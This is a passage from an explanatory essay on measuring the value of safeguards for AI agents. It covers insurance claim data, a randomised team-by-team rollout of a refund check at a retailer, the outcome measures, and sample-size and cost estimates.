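If 4% of companies without a safeguard made a claim each year, compared with 2% of those with it, an insurer would need about 1,100 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Many cyber insurers have that many customers.

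However, agents would be harder to study than ordinary computer security. A company may change its agent's model or permissions several times during a one-year policy, so the answers on its insurance form soon go out of date. Claim files may not record that an agent was involved. Most of an agent's errors are also too small to claim for. None of the refund agent's everyday mistakes would exceed a typical deductible (the part of a loss that the insured company pays), however much they add up to over a year. Claims could therefore show which safeguards prevent disasters, but they would leave out everyday losses.

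### A comparison that companies could run

A company can measure those everyday losses itself by introducing a safeguard in some teams before others. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether it should send a refund to an employee whenever the product in the complaint differs from the product in the refund. It has eight customer-service teams, each responsible for 250 of the agent's refunds a day. It draws lots to decide the order, and two more teams get the new check every two weeks:

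| Weeks | Teams with the check | Teams without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 | 8 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5–6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7–8 | 6 | 2 |
| 9–10 | 8 | 0 |

A holiday sale or a model update affects teams with and without the check at the same time. If the retailer instead switched the check on everywhere and compared this month with last month, such an event could produce the whole difference. The teams are chosen by lot because the keenest managers would otherwise volunteer first, and their teams may already make fewer mistakes. Anthropic's comparison of real coding sessions had this self-selection problem, since users chose whether to rely on manual approval.

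The retailer should decide beforehand what to measure:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Harm | Money lost to wrong refunds, from a random sample of completed refunds in every team |
| Near misses | Wrong refunds that the check stopped before payment |
| Delay | Time from complaint to refund, including for customers whose refund was correct |
| Cost | Staff time and computing |

The random sample is essential because staff could report more errors once the new check is in place, even as harm falls. The people who examine the sample should use the same method for every team and, if possible, not know which teams have the check. Near misses need a separate count because they will rise as soon as the check starts working.

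Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and the check would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the retailer would need to examine about 4,700 refunds with the check and 4,700 without it, and somewhat more if the teams differ a lot. At two minutes each, that takes about 313 hours of staff time, or $9,400 at $30 an hour. Halving the errors would save almost $97,000 a year before the cost of the extra reviews, so the experiment is worth doing even if there is a fair chance the check is useless.

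Many organisations already roll agents out gradually, which is the hard part of setting up a proper comparison. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, for example, gave coding agents to its own staff before other agencies. Organisations would also need to choose the order at random and examine the same sample everywhere. Managers might object to withholding a safeguard that they think works. But a company that can train only two teams at a time has to make the others wait anyway, and it can exclude from the comparison any safeguard that would be plainly reckless to withhold, such as a daily spending cap.

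The method won't work for rare events. If the agent's token is stolen only once every few years, there will almost certainly be no thefts in any team during the ten weeks. Companies could pool their results, as insurers do, but they would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. In the meantime, the retailer can give a tester a working token and measure how much test money they can move before someone stops the payments.
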